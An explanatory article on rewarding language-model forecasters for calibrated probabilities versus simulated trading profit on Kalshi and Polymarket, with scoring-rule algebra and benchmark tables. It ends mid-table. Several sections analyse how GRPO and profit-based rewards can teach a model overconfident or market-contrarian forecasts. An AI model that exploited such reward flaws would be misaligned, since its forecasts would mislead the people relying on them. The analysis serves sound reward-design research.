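# Rewarding language-model forecasters for forecasting skill rather than trading profit

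## Prediction markets, scoring rules and training on outcomes

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event, such as an election result or an interest-rate decision. Traders read a contract's price as a rough probability of the event. Developers now train large language models to forecast the same kinds of events, and the markets provide them with questions that get a definite answer and prices to compare with the model's forecasts.

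During training, the developer has to choose whether to reward the model for the accuracy of its stated probabilities or for the money that trading on them would have made on the market. Accuracy and profit often don't increase together.

### Contracts and order books

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission uses the term "event contract" for derivatives that depend on the outcome of some occurrence and typically have a binary payoff (Federal Register notice, 2026). Suppose a YES contract costs $0.40 and pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. On the American exchange Kalshi, another trader pays $0.60 for the opposite contract, NO, and whoever is right collects the whole dollar (Kalshi, *Working with Event Contracts*). If the event has a 40% chance, the YES contract is worth $0.40 on average. A probability derived from prices in this way is called a market-implied probability.

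The $0.40 price comes from the order book, the list of all open offers to buy and sell, and is not set by the exchange. Polymarket, the other large exchange, explains its order book with an example that fits this contract. The highest price any buyer offers (the bid) is $0.34, and the lowest any seller will accept (the ask) is $0.40, so the gap between them (the spread) is $0.06. Someone who wants to buy the contract immediately pays the ask, and someone who wants to sell it immediately gets the bid. Polymarket would display the midpoint, $0.37, although it may be impossible to trade at that price.

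The NO side of the book mirrors the YES side. A bid of $0.34 for YES is equivalent to an offer to sell NO at $0.66, so someone who bought NO at that price and YES at $0.40 would pay $1.06 for a pair that always returns $1. Kalshi explains that the sum must be above a dollar because otherwise the people bidding for YES and for NO would already have traded with each other.

An ask is good only for as many contracts as sellers have offered at that price. The quantity waiting at each price is the depth of the book. In the example in Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, sellers offer 5,010 YES contracts at $0.74 and buyers bid for 75,000 at $0.71. For the $0.40 contract, suppose that 100 are on offer at $0.40 and another 100 at $0.43. An order for 200 then costs $83, or 41.5 cents each, and the purchase itself raises the price. Prediction markets depend for much of their depth on market makers, traders who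 keep both bids and asks in the book. A market maker who buys at $0.34 and sells at $0.40 keeps six cents without needing an opinion about the event, but Feil and Nendel (2026), in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, stress the risk of holding contracts mostly on one side at settlement.

Settlement turns contracts into cash once the outcome is known. On Polymarket, anyone can propose the outcome of an ordinary event market by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal stands. After two disputes, holders of a crypto token vote on the outcome, and a disputed case takes four to six days in total. Winning contracts then redeem for $1. The outcome is judged by the market's written rules rather than its title. This matters for training because a developer who takes outcomes from the exchange scores the model against whatever this process decided.

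### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 0.40 scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, and one who answers 0.50 to everything always scores 0.25. For questions with several outcomes, the score is the sum of the squared differences. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and higher scores are better.

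Both are proper scoring rules. In the definition that Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, use, a rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose that a forecaster agrees with the $0.40 price and believes that the event has a 40% chance. If she reports r, her expected Brier score is

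0.4 × (1 − r)² + 0.6 × r² = 0.24 + (r − 0.4)².

The 0.24 is the uncertainty of the event, and no report can reduce it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only at r = 0.4. The table gives the expected score for four reports. It also includes the absolute error, |r − outcome|, which isn't a proper score, though it looks just as reasonable.

| Report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected absolute error (lower is better) |
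|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.75 | 0.52 |
| 0.40 (honest) | 0.24 | −0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.98 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.40 | minus infinity | 0.40 |

Under absolute error, the forecaster gets her best expected score by giving the event a probability of 0, even though she believes it could happen. A model trained on that score would learn to round its forecasts to 0 or 1.

The two proper scoring rules, Brier and log, differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier score of a yes/no forecast can never be worse than 1, while the log score has no limit on how bad it can get. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) had to set a floor of −5 on the logarithmic reward to keep infinities out of the training.

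### Training on outcomes

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model produces an answer, a program computes a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The program can check a mathematics or coding answer immediately, but it can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. The developer must therefore either wait for the event or use questions that have already resolved and withhold all information from after a chosen date.

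In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved yes/no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while it was open and gave the model the question and news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², where p is the model's probability and y the outcome. An answer with no readable probability received −1, the lowest possible reward. They used each question only once, in chronological order, because on a second pass the model would have learned the outcomes themselves. *FutureWorld* (2026), a live training environment, uses the same reward and penalty.

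A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including any research the model does. *FutureWorld* treats the model's search queries as its own actions, but not the text that comes back, so training can reinforce a good choice of query without teaching the model to write search results.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes several rollouts of the same question (four in the GRPO runs of Turtel and colleagues, 16 or 32 in Levy's), and each rollout gets an "advantage",

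advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation.

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In Levy's example, a model fails a hard mathematics problem 31 times and succeeds once, and the algorithm strongly reinforces the reasoning that succeeded. The baseline comes from the group itself, so no second model is needed to estimate how good a reward is for a given question.

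When outcomes are uncertain, dividing by the standard deviation can make a strictly proper reward lose that property during training. Suppose the event behind the $0.40 contract really has a 40% chance, and two rollouts give forecasts of 0.40 and 0.10. In a group of two, the division turns the advantages into +1 and −1 however small the difference in reward. The 0.10 forecast gets the +1 whenever the event fails to happen, which is 60% of the time, so on average the algorithm pushes the model towards 0.10. Without the division, the size of the difference matters. The 0.10 forecast scores 0.15 higher when the event doesn't happen and 0.45 lower when it does, so the 0.40 forecast scores 0.09 higher on average.

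*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traces overconfidence on chance outcomes to GRPO and notes that, without the division by the standard deviation of rewards, the gradient estimate is proportional to an unbiased one. In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, standard GRPO without further safeguards put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division reduced that share to 7.9%.

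A second difficulty is noise. The reward is based on a yes or no outcome instead of the 40% probability, so a rollout with a less accurate probability can score higher by chance. Levy tested the effect of this noise on school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one condition, the model was rewarded according to its distance from the true answer. In another, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew a random 0 or 100 accordingly, and rewarded the model for closeness to that draw. The model reached about 75% correct when trained on true answers, but averaged about 65% when trained on random draws, no better than a model rewarded only for correct formatting (about 67.5%). Levy later added that these runs had kept the division by the standard deviation, which weakens the result, so the figures probably understate how much a model can learn from outcomes.

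Levy's remedy was to train on Polymarket's current prices as if they were the true probabilities. This removes the randomness of individual outcomes from the reward. It also makes the market's price the highest-scoring answer, so a model can't gain reward by being more accurate than the market.

### Profit without forecasting

Rewarding the model for profit seems to avoid that ceiling, since a trader who agrees with the price makes nothing. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a similar approach called "market-based scoring", which judges a forecaster by the results of an investor who trades on the forecaster's probabilities. But some of the profit it finds on the exchange PredictIt came from contracts that stayed below their maximum of $1.00, and it attributes that profit to the exchange's rules rather than to better forecasting.

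Simulated bets by Turtel and colleagues show how far the two measures can diverge. Their best model had a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 test questions, against 0.151 for Polymarket's prices at the same moments. One-share bets on all those questions, with a cent added to each for costs, would nevertheless have made $52. The authors' reading is that a model can be less accurate than the market overall and still hold some information that the price lacks. That may be right. But the dollar figure alone cannot settle it, because trading profit has at least five sources other than better probabilities:

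- Arbitrage exploits prices that don't fit together. If exactly one of three candidates must win and their contracts cost $0.40, $0.35 and $0.20, a trader can buy one of each for $0.95 and is certain to collect $1.
- Speed pays when news has come out and the price has yet to move. Suppose an official announcement makes the event certain while an offer at $0.40 is still in the book: the first trader to take it makes 60 cents, provided that the seller, who as Feil and Nendel point out can cancel when news arrives, is slower.
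- Platforms sometimes pay subsidies to people who hold positions. On 19 July 2026, according to Feil and Nendel, Polymarket offered 3.25% a year on eligible positions in certain long-dated markets, among them the winner of the 2028 presidential election.
- Bet sizing can turn the same forecast into a gain or a loss. Gu and colleagues construct a three-way event on which the forecaster is somewhat closer to the truth than the market, yet would lose 28 cents per dollar staked, on average, with the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for sizing bets; stakes in proportion to the gap between forecast and price would make money.
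- Luck needs no edge at all. Someone who buys the $0.40 contract when the true chance is exactly 40% can expect to break even before fees, but four times in ten walks away with 60 cents.

Scoring the stated probability removes the effects of stakes and interest payments, since a Brier score involves neither. It does not remove luck, and a forecaster who has seen later news than the market will still look skilful. Any reward design therefore has to be checked for which of these factors it still rewards.

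## How trading profit splits into accuracy, disagreement and cost

Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Kalshi Research and so has a tie to the exchanges under study, give a formula that separates accuracy from the rest of trading profit. It applies to a bettor who chooses stakes to match a proper scoring rule:

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

The score gap is the forecaster's score minus the market's on the same question at the same time, signed so that a positive gap means the forecaster scored better. It is the only one of the three terms that depends on whether the forecast was right. Divergence is the distance between the forecast and the market price, and is never negative. The liquidity loss is the extra money the bettor pays because her own buying uses up the cheapest offers.

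### One contract

Let p be the forecast, q the price of a YES contract and y the outcome, 1 or 0. The bet that matches the Brier score is 2(p − q) YES contracts. If that number is negative, the bettor buys 2(q − p) NO contracts. Suppose for now that the price stays at q however many she buys. Each YES contract gains y − q, so her profit is 2(p − q)(y − q). The same formula holds for NO contracts because both factors change sign.

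The Brier scores come out of this with school algebra. Since p − y equals (p − q) − (y − q), squaring gives

(p − y)² = (p − q)² − 2(p − q)(y − q) + (q − y)².

The middle term is the profit with a minus sign. Moving it to the other side gives

2(p − q)(y − q) = [(q − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − q)².

The bracketed term is the score gap, which is the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's. It is positive when the forecaster is more accurate, because lower Brier scores are better. The last term is the divergence. The equation holds for each outcome, so it also holds on average, whatever the true probability.

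Gu and colleagues use this split to explain how an inaccurate forecaster can make money. Suppose a contract costs $0.50, the forecaster says 0.90 and the true probability is 0.60. Her forecast is off by 0.30 and the market's by 0.10. She buys 0.8 contracts. If the event happens, she gains $0.40, which is a score gap of 0.24 plus a divergence of 0.16. If it doesn't, she loses $0.40, which is a score gap of −0.56 plus a divergence of 0.16. Weighted by the true probability, the score gap averages −0.08 and the divergence 0.16, so her average profit is $0.08.

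She makes money because she was right that the contract was too cheap, and anyone would have been right to buy it at that price. The next table changes only the forecast, keeping the price at $0.50 and the true probability at 0.60.

| Forecast | Score gap | Divergence | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 (true) | +0.01 | 0.01 | +0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.04 | +0.04 |
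| 0.90 | −0.08 | 0.16 | +0.08 |
| 1.00 | −0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 |

The score gap is largest when the forecast equals the true probability. Profit keeps growing as the forecast rises to 1.00, because a more extreme forecast leads to a larger stake at the same favourable price. Any reward based on simulated profit has to deal with this. Dividing profit by the money staked doesn't help much here, because every forecast above 0.50 earns the same 20 cents per dollar.

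### Errors the market doesn't share

The example reflects a more general result. In *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, which covers stock trading and sports betting, Hubáček and Šír (2020) prove that a trader can make systematic profits with a model that predicts worse than the market price, provided that its errors differ enough from the market's.

The one-contract equation shows why. Write e for the forecaster's error (forecast minus true probability) and m for the market's error (price minus true probability). The expected profit of the matching bet is then

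2m² − 2em.

Averaged over many questions, this profit is twice the market's mean squared error minus twice the average product of the model's and the market's errors. The model's own squared error doesn't appear in the formula. A model that copies the price has the same error as the market (e = m), so it earns nothing. If the two errors are unrelated and their product averages zero, the model earns twice the market's mean squared error, however inaccurate its forecasts are.

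Hubáček and Šír attribute this to an advantage of the market taker, the trader who accepts prices that others have posted. A market maker has to quote a price for everything and loses money wherever the quote is wrong, while the taker chooses what to buy. They therefore recommend training a betting model to be less correlated with the market, even though this makes it somewhat less accurate. That is reasonable advice for making money, but it can be a problem for anyone who wants good probabilities, because it means that a training signal based on profit can favour disagreement with the market over accuracy.

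Differing wildly from the market lowers the return per dollar, though, because larger errors produce larger stakes for the same expected profit. The spread then takes a larger share of that return. Hubáček and Šír mostly leave the spread out of their theory, but their experiments with real data include it.

### Several outcomes and the Kelly criterion

With two outcomes, if a forecaster's probability is closer to the true probability than the market price is, both probabilities lie on the same side of the price, so buying the outcome she thinks is underpriced has positive expected profit. With three or more outcomes, a more accurate forecast no longer guarantees this, and her expected profit depends on how much she stakes on each outcome.

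The general version of the matching bet starts from the form that all proper scoring rules share. As *A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning for Prediction Markets* (2023) sets out, the score of a list of probabilities **p** when outcome y occurs is

S(**p**, y) = G(**p**) + ∇G(**p**) · (**1**_y − **p**),

where G is a convex function (one that curves upwards), ∇G is its slope in each direction, and **1**_y is a list with 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 elsewhere. The matching bet is ∇G(**p**) − ∇G(**q**) contracts. For the Brier score, G is the sum of the squared probabilities, apart from a constant, and the bettor buys 2(pᵢ − qᵢ) contracts on each outcome i. For the log score she buys ln pᵢ − ln qᵢ. In both cases a negative number means buying NO.

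The algebra then runs as before, with the squared difference replaced by a Bregman divergence,

D(**q**, **p**) = G(**q**) − G(**p**) − ∇G(**p**) · (**q** − **p**).

The divergence is the height of G at the market price above the flat surface that touches G at the forecast. G is convex, so it never falls below that surface, and the divergence can't be negative.

These numbers are for Gu and colleagues' three-outcome event, on which Kelly stakes lose 28 cents per dollar. The outcomes are called A, B and C.

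| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Contracts bought under Kelly | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.40 |
| Matching bet (minus means NO) | −0.32 | +0.44 | −0.12 |

Both the forecaster and the market are badly wrong about C. The forecaster is slightly less wrong overall, with a summed squared distance from the truth of 0.918 against the market's 0.980, so her score gap is about +0.062. A Kelly bettor with one dollar splits it in proportion to the forecaster's probabilities, spending 64 cents on A, 32 on B and 4 on C, which buys the numbers of contracts in the table. On average, those contracts pay back 8 cents on A, 32 on B and 32 on C, for a total of 72 cents.

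With the matching bet, the same forecast earns about 14 cents, of which 0.062 is score gap and 0.078 is divergence. All the gain comes from betting against A, whose price of 0.80 was far too high. The bet on B breaks even because B was correctly priced, and the small bet against C loses money. The Kelly bettor instead avoids C, the likely winner, more than A, because the Kelly criterion uses the ratio of forecast to price. Her forecast is 40% of the price for C and 80% for A, even though she disagrees with the market by many more percentage points on A.

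The example depends on the choice of the Brier score. Under the log score, this forecaster does much worse than the market, averaging −2.73 against −2.09, because she gave the likely outcome only 4%. When outcome y occurs, a Kelly bettor's dollar becomes p_y/q_y dollars, so the logarithm of her wealth changes by exactly the difference between her log score and the market's. Hubáček and Šír note that a bettor with a better log score than the market is therefore sure to profit in the long run with Kelly stakes. Whether a forecaster is more accurate than the market thus depends on the scoring rule, and each rule has its own way of betting.

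Betting only where the disagreement is largest can also lose money. In another of Gu and colleagues' examples, the market gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01, the forecaster gives 0.61, 0.39 and 0, and the true probabilities are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. Her forecast is closer to the truth overall than the market's because she gives the market's favourite a much lower probability. However, she disagrees slightly more on the first outcome (by 0.51) than on the favourite (by 0.50), and buying only the first contract loses 5 cents on average.

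The paper also proves that the matching bet is essentially the only strategy that makes a positive expected profit whenever the forecast outscores the price. The only exceptions are strategies that rescale its stakes or add an equal number of contracts on every outcome. Conversely, the paper proves that such a strategy exists only if the scoring rule is strictly proper. Absolute error, for example, allows no such strategy. If an event has a 40% chance and its contract is priced at $0.40, a forecast of 0 has a better expected score than the price, but every bet breaks even on average because the price is fair.

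Classification accuracy isn't strictly proper either. It counts correct labels but doesn't measure how confident the trader should have been at the price on offer. This may partly explain the result of *The Losing Winner*, a study of Bitcoin trading, in which a small language model got better with training at classifying the next day's market as bullish, bearish or flat, but still lost money.

### Where profit equals accuracy

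An automated market maker is a program that always offers to trade and moves its price by a fixed rule after each purchase. The divergence and the liquidity loss cancel exactly in trades against such a program, so profit equals the score gap.

In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) describes a market in which each trader replaces the current price with her own probability. At settlement, she receives the score of her probability minus the score of the price she replaced. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) gives the same expression for the profit from any such trade. Because each trader's score is subtracted from the next trader's payment, the sponsor's total payment is the score of the final price minus the score of the initial one. Hanson can therefore promise that a group's estimate costs no more than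 an individual's.

The program can also sell ordinary contracts and charge for them with a cost function, a formula for the total price of each purchase. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) proves that a trader who makes the same price change earns exactly what Hanson's version would pay her, whatever the outcome. With the Brier score, each contract bought raises the price by the same amount. Someone who moves the price from q to p buys 2(p − q) contracts at an average price of (p + q)/2. Compared with buying them all at q, she pays (p − q)/2 more per contract, or (p − q)² more in total, which is the divergence.

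The forecaster who said 0.90 when the price was $0.50 would buy 0.8 contracts at an average of 70 cents. They are worth 60 cents each, so she loses 8 cents in total, which equals her score gap. A developer who rewarded a model with profits from this kind of market would in effect be using a proper scoring rule.

Kalshi and Polymarket run order books instead, where the cost of a large purchase depends on the offers other traders have posted. These offers have no particular relation to any scoring rule. In the example of the $0.40 contract, a forecast of 0.50 is closer than the price to a true probability of 0.46. If the matching bet is a thousand times larger, at 200 contracts, the score gap is worth $2 and the divergence $10, but the profit also depends on the offers in the book.

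| Where the 200 contracts come from | Total cost | Liquidity loss | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at $0.40 | $80 | $0 | $12 |
| 100 at $0.40, 100 at $0.43 | $83 | $3 | $9 |
| Automated market maker, $0.40 rising to $0.50 | $90 | $10 | $2 |
| 20 at $0.40, 180 at $0.49 | $96.20 | $16.20 | −$4.20 |

In a deep book the forecaster keeps most of the divergence, and five-sixths of her profit in the top row does not come from being more accurate than the market. In the thin book she loses money even though she is more accurate and never pays more than her own estimate. Gu and colleagues' guarantee covers the cases in between. If the divergence is at least as large as the liquidity loss, every forecast that outscores the price makes a profit on average. Smaller bets meet this condition more easily. Halving the number of contracts halves the score gap and the divergence, but it usually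 cuts the liquidity loss by more than half because the forecaster no longer reaches the expensive offers.

The spread also changes the price a forecast has to beat. If the best bid is $0.34 and the best ask is $0.40, a forecast between the two justifies no bet. A forecast above $0.40 has to beat the ask, and one below $0.34 has to beat the bid. Either is harder than beating the displayed midpoint of $0.37, so a model can outscore the midpoint and still have no profitable trade.

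Evidence from ordinary traders suggests that these costs matter a lot. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* quotes research that splits trading skill into picking the right side and getting a favourable price. The two skills are nearly independent, and the price traders get determines who profits.

Automated market makers align profit with accuracy, but the exchanges don't use them. Gu and colleagues give practical reasons. Somebody has to subsidise each automated market up front, which is hard to do for thousands of questions. The program can't change its pricing rule when news arrives, whereas a human market maker can. American derivatives regulation is also written for exchanges that use order books. Polymarket started with an automated market maker and later switched to an order book.

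### The split in 94,453 forecasts

Gu and colleagues measured these terms on 94,453 forecasts by 18 frontier models, collected with Sooth Labs. Each model had forecast at least 600 resolved events on Kalshi and Polymarket, in fields such as sports, politics, economics and crypto. The data included the bid and ask at the time of each forecast and the eventual outcome. The researchers simulated the matching bets, added up each model's score gaps and divergences, and divided both totals by the money spent. The figures below are for Brier stakes, in cents per dollar. Letters after some names mark different prompts for the same model.

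| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return | 95% interval for the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 | +27.4 to +50.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 | +16.7 to +42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 | +14.4 to +41.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 | +2.3 to +33.3 |
| Qwen 3.5+ (B) | −58.4 | +64.0 | +5.6 | −2.1 to +13.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 | −7.8 to +7.3 |
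| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 | −13.2 to −0.1 |

Even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest return, divergence contributed more than twice as much as accuracy. GPT-5.5 with prompt B is a real case like that of the forecaster who said 0.90. Its probabilities were worse than the market's, but its simulated bets made almost 17 cents per dollar. Five of the 18 models had a positive score gap. Another five had a positive return without a positive score gap, but GPT-5.5 (B) is the only one of that second group whose interval excludes zero.

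I would not put too much weight on that one case.

The interval for its score gap runs from −29.6 to −0.4, and its average score per forecast, before weighting by money spent, is not clearly different from the market's. The equation holds for any set of forecasts, prices and outcomes, so the columns always add up, and the table shows the size of each term but doesn't test the equation.

The split also depends on the scoring rule. With stakes that match the log score, and the same forecasts and prices, GPT-5.5 (B)'s accuracy shortfall shrank from −15.4 to −9.5. Its divergence fell further, from 32.2 to 21.2, so it earned 11.7 cents per dollar instead of 16.8. Log stakes grow more slowly as the gap between forecast and price widens, so the bettor puts less money on the forecasts furthest from the price.

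Gu and colleagues also tried other ways of staking on the same forecasts. Equal stakes on every market would have earned Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) about 30 cents per dollar less than the matching bets, even though both strategies always bet on the same side. An invented example shows how stake sizes alone can cause such a gap. Suppose that on nine questions the price is 0.50, the forecast 0.52 and the truth 0.45, and on a tenth the price is 0.50 while the forecast and the truth are both 0.80. The forecaster beats the market on total Brier score. Buying one contract per question loses 5 cents on each of the nine and gains 30 cents on the tenth, for a net loss of 15 cents. The matching bets are tiny on the nine questions and large on the tenth, and they earn 16 cents.

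The advantage over equal stakes was clear for all five models that beat the market. For 12 of the other 13, the interval for the difference included zero. Kelly betting was erratic. It lost the entire bankroll for Gemini 3.1 Pro (B), but for GPT-5.6 Sol it finished more than 1,200 percentage points ahead of the matching bets, though the interval is so wide that this figure means very little. The simulated Kelly bettor reinvested her winnings and could borrow, so a few overconfident forecasts were enough to wipe out her bankroll.

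All these returns come from a simulation without price impact. It charges the spread but lets the bettor buy any quantity at the quoted price, so the liquidity loss is zero. This especially favours the divergence column, because an automated market maker would take back that part of the profit in full. GPT-5.5 (B) would have lost money against such a market maker. How much of its 32.2 cents it would keep in a real order book depends on the depth at each price, which the simulation leaves out. The authors' live trial on Kalshi used real order books, but with only $200.

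The guarantee also covers only the sign of the expected profit, not its size, so the more accurate of two models that both beat the market may well earn less. Claude Fable 5, for example, had a slightly larger score gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) but made ten cents less per dollar.

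## Do more accurate models earn more?

Prophet Arena is a benchmark that measures accuracy and earnings on the same live Kalshi questions. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) used it in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* to compare 23 language models, counting different reasoning settings of one model separately. The 1,367 events, 76% of them in sport, had all resolved before 11 October 2025. A search agent running on GPT-4o gathered news for each event, and every model received the same articles along with the current Kalshi prices. Each model gave a probability for each of the event's yes/no contracts.

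The researchers measured earnings by simulating a $1 bet on every contract, buying YES if the model's probability was above the price and NO if it was below. The return is the average amount paid back per dollar, so 1.00 is break-even. They also measured calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and the calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A forecaster can have a low calibration error without being informative. For example, one that gives 50% to both an event with a 90% chance and an event with a 10% chance has no calibration error.

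The ranks in brackets are among the 23 models and a "market baseline", an imaginary forecaster that repeats the market price.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (4) | 0.943 (6) |
| Market baseline | 0.187 (3) | 0.069 (19) | 0.899 (10) |
| o3 | 0.188 (5) | 0.030 (1) | 0.959 (5) |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 (6) | 0.043 (5) | 0.864 (21) |
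| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (10) | 0.054 (11) | 0.982 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (16) | 0.058 (12) | 0.970 (2) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 (24) | 0.165 (24) | 0.884 (14) |

DeepSeek-R1 had by far the worst Brier score but earned more than Grok-4, which was among the most accurate. Across all 23 models, the rank correlation between Brier score and return is about 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

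Some of this is noise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1's return runs from 0.889 to 1.075, which includes the returns of half of the other models. The betting rule adds to the noise because a dollar buys 50 contracts at $0.02 but barely more than one at $0.95, so one winning long shot can outweigh dozens of ordinary bets. Yang and colleagues therefore also report the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average gain by its variability. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.1 drops from first to 14th and o3 ranks first, although every model's ratio is negative.

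The rule also discards most of what the Brier score measures, because a forecast affects the return only by being above or below the price. If a contract costs $0.40, forecasts of 0.41 and 0.99 lead to the same $1 bet on YES.

### Above the market baseline and below break-even

Yang and colleagues write that frontier models consistently beat the market baseline on return. In July 2026, Gu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Prophet Arena, cite the same paper for the claim that every agent loses money. The first claim compares returns with the market baseline, while the second compares them with the amount staked. The market baseline got back 89.9 cents per dollar staked and GPT-5 got back 94.3 cents, so GPT-5 beat the baseline but still lost money. Even the best return, 98.2 cents, was a loss.

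"Consistently" is too strong, though, since only nine of the 23 models had a higher return than the baseline. The baseline is also an odd comparison because it agrees with every market price and so has no reason to bet, yet the rule makes it stake $1 on every contract. In the paper's main text it bets on YES in these ties, but in the appendix it bets on NO. Not betting would have been a more natural baseline, and it would have ranked first.

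Gu and colleagues also report that several of the losing agents were more accurate than the market. On the full set of events, only GPT-5 with high reasoning had a clearly lower Brier score than the market baseline, but the intervals overlap. In a smaller sample, where the researchers had reduced sport to half of the events, three of the five models compared did better than the market.

All of these losses come from 2025 models and flat $1 bets, so they don't rule out the same forecasts making a profit with different bet sizes.

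### Winning trades and profitable trades

Other tests define accuracy as the share of trades that pick the winning side. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) gave seven models Polymarket's order books and related news, both recorded between 6 and 12 February 2026. A model could skip a market, and a trade counted only if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.6. The stake was $10 multiplied by that confidence, and the simulation filled the order from the recorded offers, starting with the cheapest. The usable data covered 5,097 markets that had resolved by 21 February.

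Gemini 3 Flash picked the winning side most often, in 75.0% of its trades, and returned 6.2% on the money it invested. MiMo-V2-Flash picked the winning side in 62.1% and returned 17.6%. The other five models lost money, and those that won more often didn't always lose less. GPT-OSS-120B won 58.0% of its trades and lost 17.8%, while Trinity-Large won 42.7% and lost 9.2%.

A model's hit rate means little unless we know the prices it paid. A contract bought at $0.90 has to win nine times out of ten to break even, and one bought at $0.05 only once in twenty. The Brier score needs only the forecast and the outcome, but Cheng and colleagues left it out, arguing that volatile markets offer no reliable reference probability. Without it, PolyBench can't show whether the models with more accurate probabilities earned more.

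It is also unclear whether the two winners had any edge. MiMo-V2-Flash's Sharpe ratio was 0.02 per trade. Even if it had made 5,097 independent trades, its average return would be only about 1.4 standard errors above zero. Both models' returns also fell sharply when the base stake was $1,000 instead of $10, because the larger orders used up the best offers.

The models labelled each trade with a strategy. Five of the seven made money on the trades they labelled as reactions to news, including three that lost money overall. They may have understood the news better than other traders did or bought before the price caught up, and the returns would look the same either way.

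In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes, with at most 15% of the account in any one market. All six lost money. In the table, the win rate is the share of positions held to settlement that made a profit.

| Model | Win rate at settlement | Return over 57 days |
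|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 checkpoint | 51.9% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.0% | −25.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30.9% | −16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.8% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 15.4% | −30.8% |

The models finished in the same order on both measures, except for GLM-4.7, which lost the least despite a low win rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurate first predictions are the main driver of returns. That is plausible, but the test covered only six models and mostly weather markets, which made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions.

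The prompt told the models that they could also profit by trading on price movements. They closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement, so much of the trading did not depend on outcomes. The ranking also depended on the end date. The Grok 4.20 checkpoint was up 15.5% on 6 February, but five days later several related positions settled against it and the account lost 9% in a single session.

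From 9 February, the same six models traded on Polymarket, where they could choose any market on the exchange, and lost only 1.1% on average. The Grok 4.20 checkpoint won 71.4% of its settled positions but lost 1.85%, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost 0.09%. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades, and its return of 0.00% was the best result.

In *The Losing Winner*, the Bitcoin study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on daily prices, trading volume and technical indicators, rewarding it for labelling the next day's market correctly. Training made the labels significantly more accurate, but the trained model earned a lower return in simulated trading than the untrained one. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a return of −14.8% for the most accurate version of the model.

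The paper attributes this to the reward ignoring how far the price moved. Suppose a model is right on nine days when Bitcoin moves by 0.5% and wrong on a tenth day when it moves by 8%. It is 90% accurate but loses about 3.5%. This is a good argument against rewarding correct labels. It has little bearing on the Brier score, because the model never had to state a probability, and Bitcoin isn't a contract that pays either $1 or nothing.

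### The same forecasts under five trading rules

Wang and colleagues' experiment is the cleanest test of how much of a return comes from something other than the forecasts. They applied five trading rules to the stored forecasts of Raven-Agent, a system they had run on Polymarket. The markets, times, prices and probabilities stayed the same, and only the choice of trades and the stakes changed.

| Trading rule | Trades | Brier score of traded forecasts | Return | 95% interval |
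|---|---|---|---|---|
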